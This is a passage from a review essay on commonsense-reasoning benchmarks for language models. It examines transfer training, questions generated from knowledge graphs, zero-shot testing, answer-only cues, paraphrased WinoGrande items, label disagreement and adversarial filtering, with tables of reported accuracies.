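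Without training on the other benchmarks, T5 scored only 34.7% after ten Social IQA items, so that training clearly helped. The gain could have come from knowledge or from practice at picking one of several written answers. RAINBOW helped more than GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of general language tasks, but this doesn't settle the question. Most tasks in those collections ask for a fixed label such as "true" rather than a choice among written options, and T5 had already trained on both collections.

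UNICORN is a T5 with 11 billion parameters, trained on RAINBOW and then on each target benchmark. Its scores of 93.9% on HellaSwag and 83.2% on Social IQA equal the top leaderboard scores of August 2020. Much of this performance probably comes from the model's size. The paper also lists a plain T5 of the same size for two benchmarks, and UNICORN beats it by 1.5 points on CosmosQA and 1.2 on CommonsenseQA. UNICORN also trained on every benchmark used to test it, so it could still learn each benchmark's shortcuts.

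### Turning facts into questions

Ma and colleagues, whose generated questions raised RoBERTa's accuracy on benchmarks it had never trained on, built them from knowledge graphs, as researchers call databases of facts like ConceptNet and ATOMIC. Each fact has a head, a relation and a tail. In one, the head is "losing weight", the relation is "used for" and the tail is "being healthier". The procedure works as follows:

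1. Write the fact as a sentence and cut off the tail. This gives the question "losing weight is for", with "being healthier" as the gold answer. Templates supply the wording where the database has none. In the list printed by *Modularized Transfer Learning with Multiple Knowledge Graphs for Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning* (2022), which reuses the method, ATOMIC's relation xWant becomes "As a result, PersonX wanted to". Ma and colleagues put a random name in place of PersonX.
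2. Discard the question if its head and its gold answer share a keyword, so that the model can't learn to match words.
3. Collect possible distractors from the tails of other facts with the same relation. The head of the other fact must share no keyword with the question's head, and the tail must not be a known answer. "Feeling better" is excluded here, because the graph lists it as another use of losing weight.
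4. Pick two of the remaining tails at random. In this case they were "embedded software" and "buying things in store".

This produced 535,000 training questions from ATOMIC and 157,000 from the other sources. If S is the average log-probability that RoBERTa gives an option's hidden tokens, training minimizes

(1/m) × Σ max(0, η − S_gold + S_distractor)

where m is the number of options and the sum runs over the distractors. The loss reaches zero once the gold answer beats every distractor by the margin η. The table compares the trained model with the same RoBERTa before this training and after ordinary fine-tuning on each benchmark.

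| RoBERTa | aNLI | CommonsenseQA | PIQA | Social IQA | WinoGrande | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 65.5% | 45.0% | 67.6% | 47.3% | 57.5% | 56.6% |
| Generated questions, all sources | 70.5% | 67.4% | 72.4% | 63.2% | 60.9% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuned on the benchmark | 85.6% | 78.5% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Share of the gap closed | 25% | 67% | 41% | 54% | 16% | 44% |

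The training questions closed 44% of the average gap, but the two largest gains are on CommonsenseQA and Social IQA, which draw on the same databases. Ma and colleagues excluded the ATOMIC facts reserved for Social IQA's development and test items. They had no such split for ConceptNet, so some training questions may state the facts behind CommonsenseQA's items.

ConceptNet also offers a shortcut on CommonsenseQA, because a model that uses ConceptNet may be able to rule out the one distractor that a crowdworker made up. According to *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, the benchmark's makers list these models separately on the leaderboard. The shortcut can't explain most of the gain, since questions from ATOMIC alone raised RoBERTa to 64.2% on CommonsenseQA.

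The generated questions are also flawed. In samples of 50 from each set, people answered 78% of the ATOMIC questions and 81% of the others correctly. One question begins "A person can", and all three options (costing several thousand dollars, expressing boredom, checking the snow level) are defensible. Keeping only the questions that were hard for simple classifiers lowered accuracy, from 64.2% to 46.4% on CommonsenseQA for RoBERTa trained on ATOMIC questions. When Ma and colleagues read the remaining questions, they found many in which a distractor was also correct. Mislabeled questions are hard to get right, so a filter that keeps hard questions will tend to keep them.

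### Better questions and better models

Later studies mostly try to fix the distractors or add facts. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *CAR*, point out that someone who has just played football may well want a drink, even if that answer is labelled wrong in the generated question. Their method also compares the broader concepts behind each fact. Because a bar and a casino are both places of entertainment, a fact about what people want at a casino can't supply a distractor for a question about a bar. *QADYNAMICS* (2023) drops distractors that are too easy and questions that look mislabelled, judging both by how a model's predictions change during training. *CANDLE* (2024) uses a large language model to write new knowledge based on ATOMIC, producing a database of six million entries.

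The highest average comes from Park, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Enhancing Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning by Integrating Visual Knowledge via Machine Imagination*. They argue that people rarely write down facts they can see, such as that butter is usually too solid to dip toast into. Their system generates a picture from each question and scores every option twice, once against the text and once against the picture. It then combines the resulting probabilities:

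P = (1 − λ) × P_text + λ × P_picture

All the models in the next table are versions of DeBERTa-v3, a newer model of about RoBERTa's size.

| DeBERTa-v3 | aNLI | CommonsenseQA | PIQA | Social IQA | WinoGrande | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned | 59.9% | 25.4% | 44.8% | 47.8% | 50.3% | 45.6% |
| Ma and colleagues, ATOMIC only | 76.0% | 67.0% | 78.0% | 62.1% | 76.0% | 71.8% |
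| Wang and colleagues | 79.6% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 64.0% | 78.2% | 73.9% |
| *CANDLE* | 81.2% | 69.9% | 80.3% | 65.9% | 78.3% | 75.1% |
| Park and colleagues | 83.4% | 76.3% | 81.4% | 69.0% | 79.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuned on the benchmark | 89.0% | 82.1% | 84.5% | 80.1% | 84.1% | 84.0% |

Park and colleagues closed 84% of the gap between the untuned model and the fine-tuned DeBERTa. This figure overstates the improvement because the untuned model scored below chance on PIQA and close to chance on CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande. The scoring method probably suits DeBERTa-v3 so badly before further training because the model was pretrained to spot replaced words rather than predict hidden ones. If scores are measured from chance level to avoid this problem, the model falls 14% short of the fine-tuned DeBERTa, compared with 28% for the original ATOMIC questions. RoBERTa, trained on questions from all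 sources, fell 33% short of its own fine-tuned version.

The 2026 result is not a pure zero-shot test, for two reasons. Park and colleagues report each benchmark's score using the value of λ that worked best on that benchmark. They also trained on about 162,000 questions that people wrote about images, so part of the result is transfer from one human-written multiple-choice dataset to another.

The pictures may add little. The system averaged 74.7% when trained only on questions and pictures derived from ATOMIC. That is less than a point above the text-only method of Wang and colleagues, which used the same database. Switching from RoBERTa to DeBERTa, with the same ATOMIC questions, had earlier raised the average by about six points, as much as all the later improvements combined.

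### Passing on explanations

A model might transfer better if it learned why an answer is right. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, had crowdworkers explain the gold answers in CommonsenseQA. For a question about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, one crowdworker wrote that such a meal usually indicates a good time. The researchers trained GPT-1 to write similar explanations when given only the question and answer options. BERT then chose an answer based on the question and GPT-1's explanation.

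Adding generated explanations raised development-set accuracy from 63.8% to 72.6% on an early version of CommonsenseQA with three options. On the final version, with five options, BERT scored 55.7% with the explanations and 56.7% without them.

For the transfer test, the GPT model trained on CommonsenseQA wrote explanations for SWAG and the story cloze task. With these explanations, BERT's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.6% on SWAG and from 89.8% to 89.5% on story cloze. The second difference is about six items and could easily be chance. BERT was trained on the target benchmark in every case, so only the GPT model's skill had to transfer, and its explanations still brought no gain.

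Some of the explanations were reasonable. In one story, the narrator dances terribly and breaks a friend's toe. GPT's explanation was that the narrator would be asked to stay home the next weekend, which is practically the right ending. Rajani and colleagues conclude that BERT failed to use such information. The information may also have been mostly unnecessary, because BERT can reach 70% on SWAG from the endings alone.

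### Learning from easy and hard items

Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*, treat reliance on cues as a failure of learning and not as a defect in the data. They use meta-learning, in which a model is trained on how well its own training works. Each round has two stages:

1. Starting from parameters θ, the model takes k ordinary training steps on small batches of the dataset, which gives new parameters θₖ.
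2. The model with parameters θₖ answers a batch from a separate set that contains both easy and hard items. Its error there determines how the original θ changes: θ ← θ − β∇L(θₖ), where L is the error and β sets the size of the step.

A rule that works only when cues are present does badly in the second stage, so training favors starting points from which the model learns something else. For COPA, the separate set was 100 items from Balanced COPA, whose twin items cancel the cues in the options. The researchers also used Commonsense Explanation, which asks why a statement such as "He drinks apple" makes no sense. Its cues are so strong that RoBERTa scored 85.4% from the options alone, where guessing would score 33.3%. The best single clue to the right answer was the word "not".

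| Model and benchmark | Training | Easy items | Hard items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large, COPA | Ordinary | 90.5% | 83.9% |
| | Balanced COPA | 90.0% | 88.1% |
| | Meta-learning | 92.6% | 89.7% |
| RoBERTa-base, COPA | Ordinary | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| | Balanced COPA | 78.4% | 78.1% |
| | Meta-learning | 87.9% | 78.4% |
| RoBERTa-large, Commonsense Explanation | Ordinary | 98.0% | 79.1% |
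| | Meta-learning | 98.9% | 87.1% |
| RoBERTa-base, Commonsense Explanation | Ordinary | 95.0% | 62.1% |
| | Meta-learning | 97.6% | 78.6% |

Meta-learning beat ordinary training on both easy and hard items every time, by up to 16.5 points, but it isn't clear that the models stopped using cues. On COPA, the smaller RoBERTa did about equally well on easy and hard items after training on Balanced COPA. After meta-learning, it did no better on hard items than it had after training on Balanced COPA, and it scored 9.5 points higher on easy items than on hard ones. That gap was wider than after ordinary training, so the model may have learned the task and the cues together.

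The study also has no control model given ordinary training on the same 450 original and 100 balanced COPA items, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the two-stage procedure and how much from the balanced items. Kavumba and colleagues tested each model only on the benchmark it had trained on, so their results concern shortcuts within a dataset and don't directly measure transfer to other benchmarks.

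### Knowledge graphs that don't help each other

In *Do Language Models Perform Generalizable Commonsense Inference?*, Wang, Ilievski and colleagues (2021) found that learning one knowledge graph doesn't make the next one easier for a model to learn, which suggests that training on facts doesn't give it a general grasp of common sense. They trained the largest version of GPT-2 to complete facts, such as writing "listen to music" as the goal of going to a concert. They used three graphs: ConceptNet, ATOMIC and TupleKB, which has scientific facts such as that salt dissolves in water. The model trained on two of the graphs and then on the third.

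Training on the first two graphs did not improve results on the third, whether the model then received 1%, 20%, 50% or all of the third graph's training facts. With one training method, it made results worse. The graphs share few facts, with only about 8% of ConceptNet's also appearing in TupleKB, so the model may have had little specific knowledge to reuse. The scores could also have missed some gains in knowledge, because they measure how closely the model's wording matches the reference answers.

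The model was also much better at facts whose tails had appeared in its training data, even though their heads were new. More training on those tails raised its scores on them but barely changed its scores on unfamiliar tails. Ma and colleagues later also found that fine-tuned models generalise poorly to new answers. Prefix-tuning, which leaves the model unchanged and trains only a short set of added inputs, had comparable accuracy and did better on unseen answers.

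*UNICORN on RAINBOW* also reports little benefit from training T5 to complete facts from ConceptNet and ATOMIC alongside a benchmark. The exception was Social IQA, where ATOMIC raised accuracy from 73.8% to 75.0%. The researchers suggest that completing a fact may be too unlike choosing an answer. That fits the gains from generated questions, which use the same databases but are in the same format as the benchmarks.

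### Knowledge or familiarity with the format?

Only the studies of generated questions measure how much of the gap closes between a model's accuracy on a benchmark it wasn't trained on and the accuracy it gets by training on that benchmark. In the other studies, the model was also trained on the benchmark it was tested on, so the gains are improvements over in-dataset accuracy.

The WinoGrande results are the best clue to what models learn from the generated questions. Training on questions generated from ATOMIC raised DeBERTa's accuracy on WinoGrande from 50.3% to 76.0%, but RoBERTa's only from 57.5% to 59.6%. Both models trained on the same kind of questions, none of which used WinoGrande's format of a sentence with a blank for one of two names. If the questions had supplied the missing knowledge, RoBERTa should have gained much more. DeBERTa had probably learned most of what it needed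 in pretraining, and learned from the questions how to use that knowledge to choose among options.

A newer result supports this. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, on generated commonsense data. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points on CommonsenseQA and 2.1 on PIQA, but the average over three benchmarks barely changed. A model that can already answer questions may have little left to gain, although the training data here was sentences rather than multiple-choice questions.

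Format can't be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa did better on Social IQA after training on questions about people than after training on questions of the same form about concepts. To measure how much of the effect is due to format, researchers could train a model on an equal number of multiple-choice questions about something unrelated, such as grammar or arithmetic, and then test it on the same five benchmarks. None of these studies did so.

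The gap may also exaggerate how much skill is missing. Shen and Kejriwal's test with the wrong questions showed that part of a fine-tuned model's score on PIQA comes from a tendency to pick certain solutions regardless of the question. A model that has never trained on PIQA could have learned just as much about everyday objects and still score several points lower.

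## Do language models tested without fine-tuning avoid the problem?

Testing a language model without fine-tuning avoids part of the problem. A model that has never trained on a benchmark can't have learned its artefacts from the training items. But the artefacts are still in the test items, and some of them help even a model trained only on ordinary text. For example, any model that assigns higher probability to human prose will tend to reject HellaSwag's machine-written distractors.

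### The case for testing without training

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue for zero-shot testing on items like WinoGrande's. No training set can cover all commonsense facts, so they argue that a model should learn only the format from the training set and get its knowledge elsewhere. For example, one WinoGrande training item asks whether a steel property or a wooden one was harder. A model trained on it may learn that steel is hard, which would help with an older puzzle about a ball that crashes through a table because "it" was made of steel, but the model would still learn nothing about materials the item doesn't mention, such as styrofoam.

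The scoring is also stricter. A model gets a point only if it answers both twin items correctly, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned on WinoGrande got 71.5% of individual twin items right but only 58.5% of pairs. On the full development set, which includes items without a twin, it scored 78.3%. These figures imply about 84% on the items without a twin, so those items are easier and may contain more cues.

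Two tests looked for cues inside the sentences, which an answer-only test can't find. One deleted both candidate answers from the sentence, and the other kept only the part with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". On these tests, the fine-tuned RoBERTa got 31% and 22% of WinoGrande pairs right, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It got 40% and 34% on the older Winograd Schema Challenge, so that benchmark has more cues of this kind.

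The zero-shot test replaces the pronoun with the correct candidate and hides the word that differs between the twin sentences. Given "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too …", a model should assign a higher probability to "large" than to "small". The reverse should hold when the sentence ends with "because the suitcase is too …".

| Model, not fine-tuned | Winograd items | Winograd pairs | WinoGrande items | WinoGrande pairs |
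| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 61.4% | 23.9% | 55.6% | 12.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 73.9% | 47.8% | 54.9% | 12.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 78.8% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Elazar and colleagues trust the WinoGrande results more, because the dataset has fewer artefacts, and conclude that the models perform randomly. But their figures don't look like random guessing. ALBERT, a relative of BERT, got both twins right in 21% of WinoGrande pairs, exactly one right in 76%, and both wrong in about 3%. Getting exactly one right means choosing the same word for both sentences, so ALBERT usually gave the same answer twice. When it gave different answers, both were right about six times out of seven. It seems to have had some relevant knowledge, which its preferences for certain words mostly hid.

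They also trained models on increasing amounts of WinoGrande data. BERT and RoBERTa improved slowly, while ALBERT improved suddenly at 500 training items and then slowly after about 2,000. They conclude that the models learned most of this ability in fine-tuning, but acknowledge that ALBERT may already have had some of the knowledge. Prior knowledge seems the better explanation for the jump, since 500 items can't teach a model much about the world.

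Newer models score well above chance. Besides GPT-4's 87.5%, the scores that *WinoWhat* collects from developers' reports include 80.2% for Llama 2 70B and 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the best current models can probably do better. It has also become harder to know whether a model has trained on a benchmark. *WinoWhat* points out that developers may have used benchmark items when later training a model to follow instructions, even if those items were absent from its pretraining text.

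### Cues that work without training

In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how much of its zero-shot score a model could get without seeing the question. They tested DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, and five smaller models trained on the same data, from which Gopher's developers had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the benchmarks. Each model chose the option with the highest average log-probability per token, first without the question and then with it. For WinoGrande, the version without the question kept only the text from the blank onwards.

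In the table, each cell gives accuracy without the question, accuracy with it, and the gap in points.

| Parameters | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Social IQA | PIQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 44 million | 25.8 / 28.0 (2.2) | 48.5 / 51.3 (2.8) | 35.5 / 42.0 (6.5) | 60.2 / 62.6 (2.4) |
| 117 million | 29.2 / 33.5 (4.3) | 50.8 / 52.0 (1.2) | 36.1 / 43.7 (7.6) | 62.1 / 65.5 (3.4) |
| About 400 million | 35.6 / 44.1 (8.5) | 49.9 / 52.2 (2.3) | 36.0 / 45.6 (9.6) | 65.9 / 70.9 (5.0) |
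| About 1.4 billion | 43.2 / 56.7 (13.5) | 49.7 / 58.1 (8.4) | 35.8 / 46.9 (11.1) | 68.4 / 74.4 (6.0) |
| About 7 billion | 50.4 / 69.5 (19.1) | 52.4 / 64.6 (12.2) | 36.9 / 48.1 (11.2) | 70.0 / 77.4 (7.4) |
| 280 billion | 57.0 / 79.1 (22.1) | 50.8 / 71.1 (20.3) | 36.3 / 50.2 (13.9) | 73.2 / 80.5 (7.3) |
| Chance level | 25 | 50 | 33.3 | 50 |

Without the question, Gopher kept 76% of its advantage over guessing on PIQA and 59% on HellaSwag, but only 18% on Social IQA and 4% on WinoGrande. Larger models also scored higher without the question on HellaSwag and PIQA. On PIQA, the gap between scores with and without the question hardly grew from 1.4 billion to 280 billion parameters, so most of the improvement in the zero-shot score would have appeared without the question too.

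Zero-shot testing avoids some shortcuts but not others. On Social IQA, fine-tuned BERT scored 45.5% from the options alone, nine points more than Gopher, which is hundreds of times larger. BERT must have learned most of the cues it used from Social IQA's training items. On PIQA, fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 73.5% without the goal, and Gopher scored 73.2% with no training on PIQA, so a model can find whatever gives away PIQA's answers without using its training set. The same is true of newer models. Reasoning models score over 80% on PIQA from the options alone, and 32-billion-parameter models keep most of their HellaSwag answers without the description.

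Li and colleagues recommend judging models by the gap between their zero-shot and answer-only scores. This is better than using the zero-shot score alone, but it gives a model no credit for knowing that a PIQA solution would never work. The largest possible gap also shrinks as the answer-only score rises. Gopher's gap on PIQA couldn't have been more than 27 points even with a perfect zero-shot score.

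The scoring method can matter as much as the model. The researchers tested the seven-billion-parameter model with different prompt formats and formulas for scoring options. Accuracy ranged from 50.8% to 70.5% on HellaSwag and from 62.5% to 78.7% on PIQA, but only from 59.7% to 62.0% on WinoGrande. One formula, PMI, discounts options that are probable without the question, so part of the range may come from removing the benefit of cues.

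Adding solved examples to the prompt made little difference except on Social IQA, where 64 examples raised Gopher's accuracy from 50.2% to 57.5%. The researchers also estimated that a model would need more than 100 trillion parameters to match people on every benchmark except HellaSwag. That forecast extrapolated from size alone, with the training data and methods held fixed, and it now looks too pessimistic. Gemma 2 27B has about a tenth of Gopher's parameters, but its reported WinoGrande score is nearly 13 points higher.

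### Word statistics in the training text

A model's pretraining text can suit a benchmark without containing any of its items. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured this by comparing how often words appear in each. If Q(w) is the share of a benchmark's words that are w, and P(w) is the same share in the training text, the unigram cross-entropy is

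UCE = −Σ Q(w) × log₂ P(w)

A lower value means a closer match. Suppose a word makes up 1% of a benchmark. If it accounts for one in 1,000 words of the training text, it adds about 0.10 bits to the total, and if it accounts for one in 4,000, it adds about 0.12.

The researchers trained models of three sizes, from 400 million to 3.36 billion parameters, on four collections of web text. Within each comparison, they kept the training method and amount of text the same so that differences between models would come from the text itself. At the largest size, they compared three collections on eight benchmarks, including HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQA and SWAG. On all eight, the collections ranked in the same order by word match as by the accuracy of the models trained on them.

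Models trained on the text collection with the best reputation did not always score highest. Those trained on C4, an older collection, led on HellaSwag and PIQA, while those trained on the newer DCLM led on Social IQA and SWAG. A developer who chose training text by HellaSwag scores would therefore pick a different collection from one who used Social IQA.

Collections also differ in subject and quality, so these comparisons can't show that word statistics cause the difference in accuracy. To test for a cause more directly, Kim and colleagues selected documents within each collection. They calculated how removing each document would change the match with seven target benchmarks, and kept the 20% that improved the match most. The targets included HellaSwag, PIQA and SWAG but not CommonsenseQA or Social IQA. They then trained some new models on 70 billion tokens from the selected documents and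 others on the same amount of randomly chosen text, with three runs each.

Selecting text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, raised average accuracy on the targets from 59.1% to 61.9% for a 1.34-billion-parameter model and from 62.8% to 64.6% for a 3.33-billion-parameter model. The average on four other tests, including CommonsenseQA and Social IQA, rose by less than a point, which is within the variation between runs for the smaller model. With DCLM, accuracy on the targets rose each time the researchers kept fewer documents, by about 14 points per bit of UCE, while accuracy on the other tests showed no trend. This resembles the earlier transfer results, in that suiting the training text to some commonsense benchmarks did little for others.

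Contamination explains little of the effect. The researchers searched samples of the training text for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks and found matches for at most 0.3% of HellaSwag items and 0.12% of PIQA items. When they removed the matching documents from DCLM and repeated the selection and training, 3.4 points of a 4.1-point gain remained.

Some of this gain may not come from a shortcut. Documents that share words with PIQA are more likely to be about household objects, so a model may learn about those objects from them as well as becoming more familiar with PIQA's wording. UCE ignores word order and can't separate these two effects. It also failed to predict which text was best for tests of grammar and arithmetic, or for *Global PIQA*. The selection used the benchmarks' own words, so the gains are an upper limit on what this kind of matching can do. Except for a few checks, the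 study covers only base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions.

The study also illustrates how commonsense benchmarks can still help compare training data in 2026, because small models score far enough below the maximum for differences to show. The researchers tested a 30-billion-parameter model in the same study on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

### Paraphrasing WinoGrande

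If a model understands a sentence, rewording it shouldn't change the answer. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues tested this in *WinoWhat* by rewriting WinoGrande's 1,267 validation items so that the blank comes last. For example, the item about Robert and Samuel could end "so the one with less time to get ready for school was …". The researchers generated paraphrases with five language models, picked the best one for each item, and edited 433 by hand. They left out 82 items that were ungrammatical or otherwise unsuitable.

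| Model | Original | Paraphrased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 56% |
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 52% |

All the models did worse on the paraphrases, and the ten in the main comparison lost 6 to 12 points. The researchers conclude that WinoGrande overestimates how well models reason. The 66% measured for Gemma 2 27B may be unreliable, because Google reports 83.7% for this model and the smaller 9B version scored higher than 66%. The set-up may not have suited the 27B model. The Llama 2 scores are close to the reported ones.

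To test whether memorisation caused the drop, the researchers searched the training text of two model families for complete WinoGrande items. Pythia's training text contained none, yet the largest Pythia model's accuracy still fell by 11 points. The text used for the first LLaMA models contained 22 items, all from academic papers, and the models did not do significantly better on those. A test with 22 items could easily miss a real difference, and the lowest p-value was 0.054. But the 22 items are only 1.7% of the set, so if a model would have got 70% of them right anyway, memorising all of them would add just half a point to its score.

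Memorisation may matter more for the Winograd Schema Challenge, which appears widely on the web. On 100 of its items, Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell from 88% to 66% after paraphrasing. On 100 items from WinoGrande's test set, whose gold answers are private, it fell from 79% to 70%.

The change in scoring is a more serious problem for the main result. For the original items, the researchers put each candidate into the blank and compared the probability of the words that follow, which are the same for both candidates. In the paraphrases nothing follows the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the candidates themselves. A model may assign "Robert" a higher probability than "Samuel" because it is a more common name, much as ALBERT tended to keep choosing one word. The researchers consider the new method a better measure of understanding, but they acknowledge that it could explain the drop.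 Paraphrases that keep the blank in the middle would allow the same scoring for both versions.

### Do the scores predict anything else?

A benchmark with artefacts could still be useful if it has predictive validity, meaning that models that do well on it also do well on other tasks that need common sense. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested the predictive validity of WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and PIQA with 23 models from six families. They also used a revised version of each benchmark, such as *WinoWhat* for WinoGrande, in which other researchers had paraphrased or filtered the items.

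They compared the results with accuracy on eight other tasks. To see whether commonsense scores add anything to a general measure of ability, they predicted each model's performance first from its size and its scores on tests of grammar, mathematics and science, and then with its commonsense scores added. Each time, they fitted the prediction on five model families and tested it on the sixth.

The table gives the best R² achieved with commonsense scores. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than predicting the average for every model. The first figure is for accuracy and the second is for macro-F1, which gives each possible answer equal weight.

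| Task | Items | What the model must work out | Prediction with commonsense scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False Beliefs | 192 | What a character believes | 0.48 / 0.27 |
| TRIP | 100 | Physical changes and consequences | 0.45 / 0.40 |
| Presupposition | 201 | What a sentence takes for granted | 0.24 / 0.08 |
| Implicature | 121 | What a speaker implies | Better than average on macro-F1 only |
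| Indirect Requests | 64 | Whether a remark is a request | Better than average on macro-F1 only |
| TimeDial | 60 | Timing of events in a dialogue | Better than average on accuracy, the only measure used |
| SARC7 | 100 | Kinds of sarcasm | Worse than average |
| CEI | 31 | What a speaker feels | Worse than average |

Commonsense scores clearly helped predict performance on only two tasks, False Beliefs and TRIP. For False Beliefs, adding them raised the R² for accuracy by 0.77, because the prediction without them was worse than guessing the average. Gevers and Daelemans suggest that these two tasks may be the most predictable because they resemble the benchmarks. In both tasks, the model picks the option that fits the situation described.

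The simple correlations showed a similar pattern. They compare rankings, with 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. WinoGrande's correlation with False Beliefs was 0.88, and most of the other significant positive correlations also involved False Beliefs or TRIP. After the researchers allowed for model size, family and scores on the control tests, no correlation remained significant. Commonsense scores may still contain something specific to common sense, because allowing for so many factors with only 23 models leaves little information to detect a relationship, and some of the estimates, such as HellaSwag's with TRIP, were still large.

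The rankings were of little help in choosing a model. On average, a model's accuracy rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on another task by about six places, compared with the 7.7 places expected among 23 models if the two rankings were unrelated. Across all the comparisons, benchmarks also predicted tasks in their own area, such as social reasoning, less well than tasks in other areas.

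The revised benchmarks predicted no better than the originals. Most ranked the models in nearly the same order as the originals did. *WinoWhat* changed the order but was less predictive, and its correlation with False Beliefs was only 0.35. This adds to the doubt about its scoring, because the correlation should have gone up if paraphrasing had removed a shortcut and left a purer measure of common sense.

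Some of the failures to predict may be due to the tasks rather than the benchmarks. CEI has 31 items, so each model's score has a margin of error of up to 18 points, and nothing could predict such a noisy ranking well. The two tasks with the most items, Presupposition and False Beliefs, were among the three that commonsense scores helped predict on both measures. The study also covers only models released between 2022 and 2024 with downloadable weights and at most 72 billion parameters. All the tests used the probabilities that models assigned to the answer options, so the results may be weak evidence of how today's models behave when they write out an answer.

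### When people disagree with the gold answer

Zero-shot testing also makes wrong answers harder to interpret. Without fine-tuning, a model can't learn a benchmark's labelling conventions, so it has to choose the answer that seems most sensible, and people don't always agree on which one that is.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, sampled 125 items from each of Social IQA and CommonsenseQA. Five people rated the plausibility of each option from 1 to 5 without seeing the other options. In 22.4% of the items, the option with the highest average rating was not the gold answer. One such item asks how Ash feels after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. Of the options "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud", people rated "proud" highest, but it isn't the gold answer.

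This doesn't mean 22.4% of the gold answers are wrong. An average of five ratings is imprecise, and when other people saw all the options together, their majority choice matched the gold answer on over 87% of items. But the researchers read the disputed items and found many were ambiguous or had options that didn't fit the question. Most of the undisputed items they read had no obvious problem.

| | Social IQA, disputed | Social IQA, other | CommonsenseQA, disputed | CommonsenseQA, other |
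| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 71.2% | 94.4% | 70.4% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4 | 53.8% | 89.9% | 59.3% | 92.0% |
| Average of nine models | 53.8% | 84.1% | 63.4% | 82.8% |

The disputed items have a large effect on comparisons between models and people. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-4 scored 84.3% overall and people scored 87.4%. The disputed items are less than a quarter of the total but account for about six sevenths of that gap. On the rest, GPT-4 and people did about equally well. On Social IQA, the disputed items account for about half of a seven-point gap.

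Very high scores on these items are also suspicious. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score only a little over 87%. To do much better, it would need to predict the gold answer when most people choose something else. It might have seen the items before or be using a cue. Or the majority may have misread some questions that the model interpreted correctly.

Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, found the same link between disagreement and accuracy on a simpler task. They had five crowdworkers judge whether each of 2,000 sentences, such as "He drinks apple", was plausible. All five agreed on 62% of the sentences, one dissented on 25%, and two dissented on 13%. On 100 sentences from each group, ChatGPT matched the majority's judgment 95%, 90% and 70% of the time, and the dataset's own gold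 answers 95%, 86% and 76% of the time.

The choice of standard therefore changed ChatGPT's score by four to six points on sentences that people disagreed about. It would hardly change the score over the whole dataset, because most sentences are undisputed and the two changes go in opposite directions. With the groups weighted by size, ChatGPT scores about 90% under either standard.

Kejriwal and colleagues also warn that a difference of three to five points between two systems may be due to noise in the labels. They base this on another dataset, where they scored each of six annotators against the other five and found margins of error of about that size. But an accuracy of 90% on 300 questions has a margin of error of about 3.4 points even if every label is certain, so those margins mostly reflect the number of questions. The warning is still sensible for small tests.

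*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) argues that common sense has no single correct answer to test against. In the study, 2,046 people said whether they agreed with statements and whether they thought most others would. Each of the 4,407 statements received about 23 ratings. The researchers gave each statement a score for how widely people shared a view of it and how well they predicted that view. When they split the people into two random groups, the groups' scores had a correlation of only 0.60. The best of 35 language models had a correlation of 0.43 with the human scores.

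They also scored each model as if it were a participant, based on how often it agreed with the majority and how often it predicted the majority's view. Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the median person, and the top model scored higher than 64.5% of people.

People probably disagree more about these statements than about most benchmark items. The statements include aphorisms and lines from political campaign emails, and nearly half of the people asked disagreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up". Statements of fact got more agreement than opinions. The correlation of 0.60 is also low partly because each statement got only about a dozen ratings from each half of the sample. A multiple-choice item requires less agreement, since people can agree on the best option even if they doubt that any of them is certain.

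## Can a benchmark be built or repaired so that shortcuts fail?

Benchmark makers can block particular shortcuts, but no method so far has blocked all of them, and several repairs that worked against one model failed against the next. The simplest repairs replace distractors that a model can spot, or remove items whose answers it can predict. Others add questions that reverse the gold answer, or remove the answer options.

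### Replacing distractors that a model can spot

SWAG was the first commonsense benchmark built by adversarial filtering. Zellers and colleagues began with 1,023 machine-written endings for each video caption and provisionally picked nine as distractors. They then repeated four steps:

1. Split the items at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Train a classifier on the training part to distinguish real endings from machine-written ones.
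3. In each test item, find the distractors that the classifier scores below the real ending.
4. Replace two of them with unused endings that the classifier scores higher.

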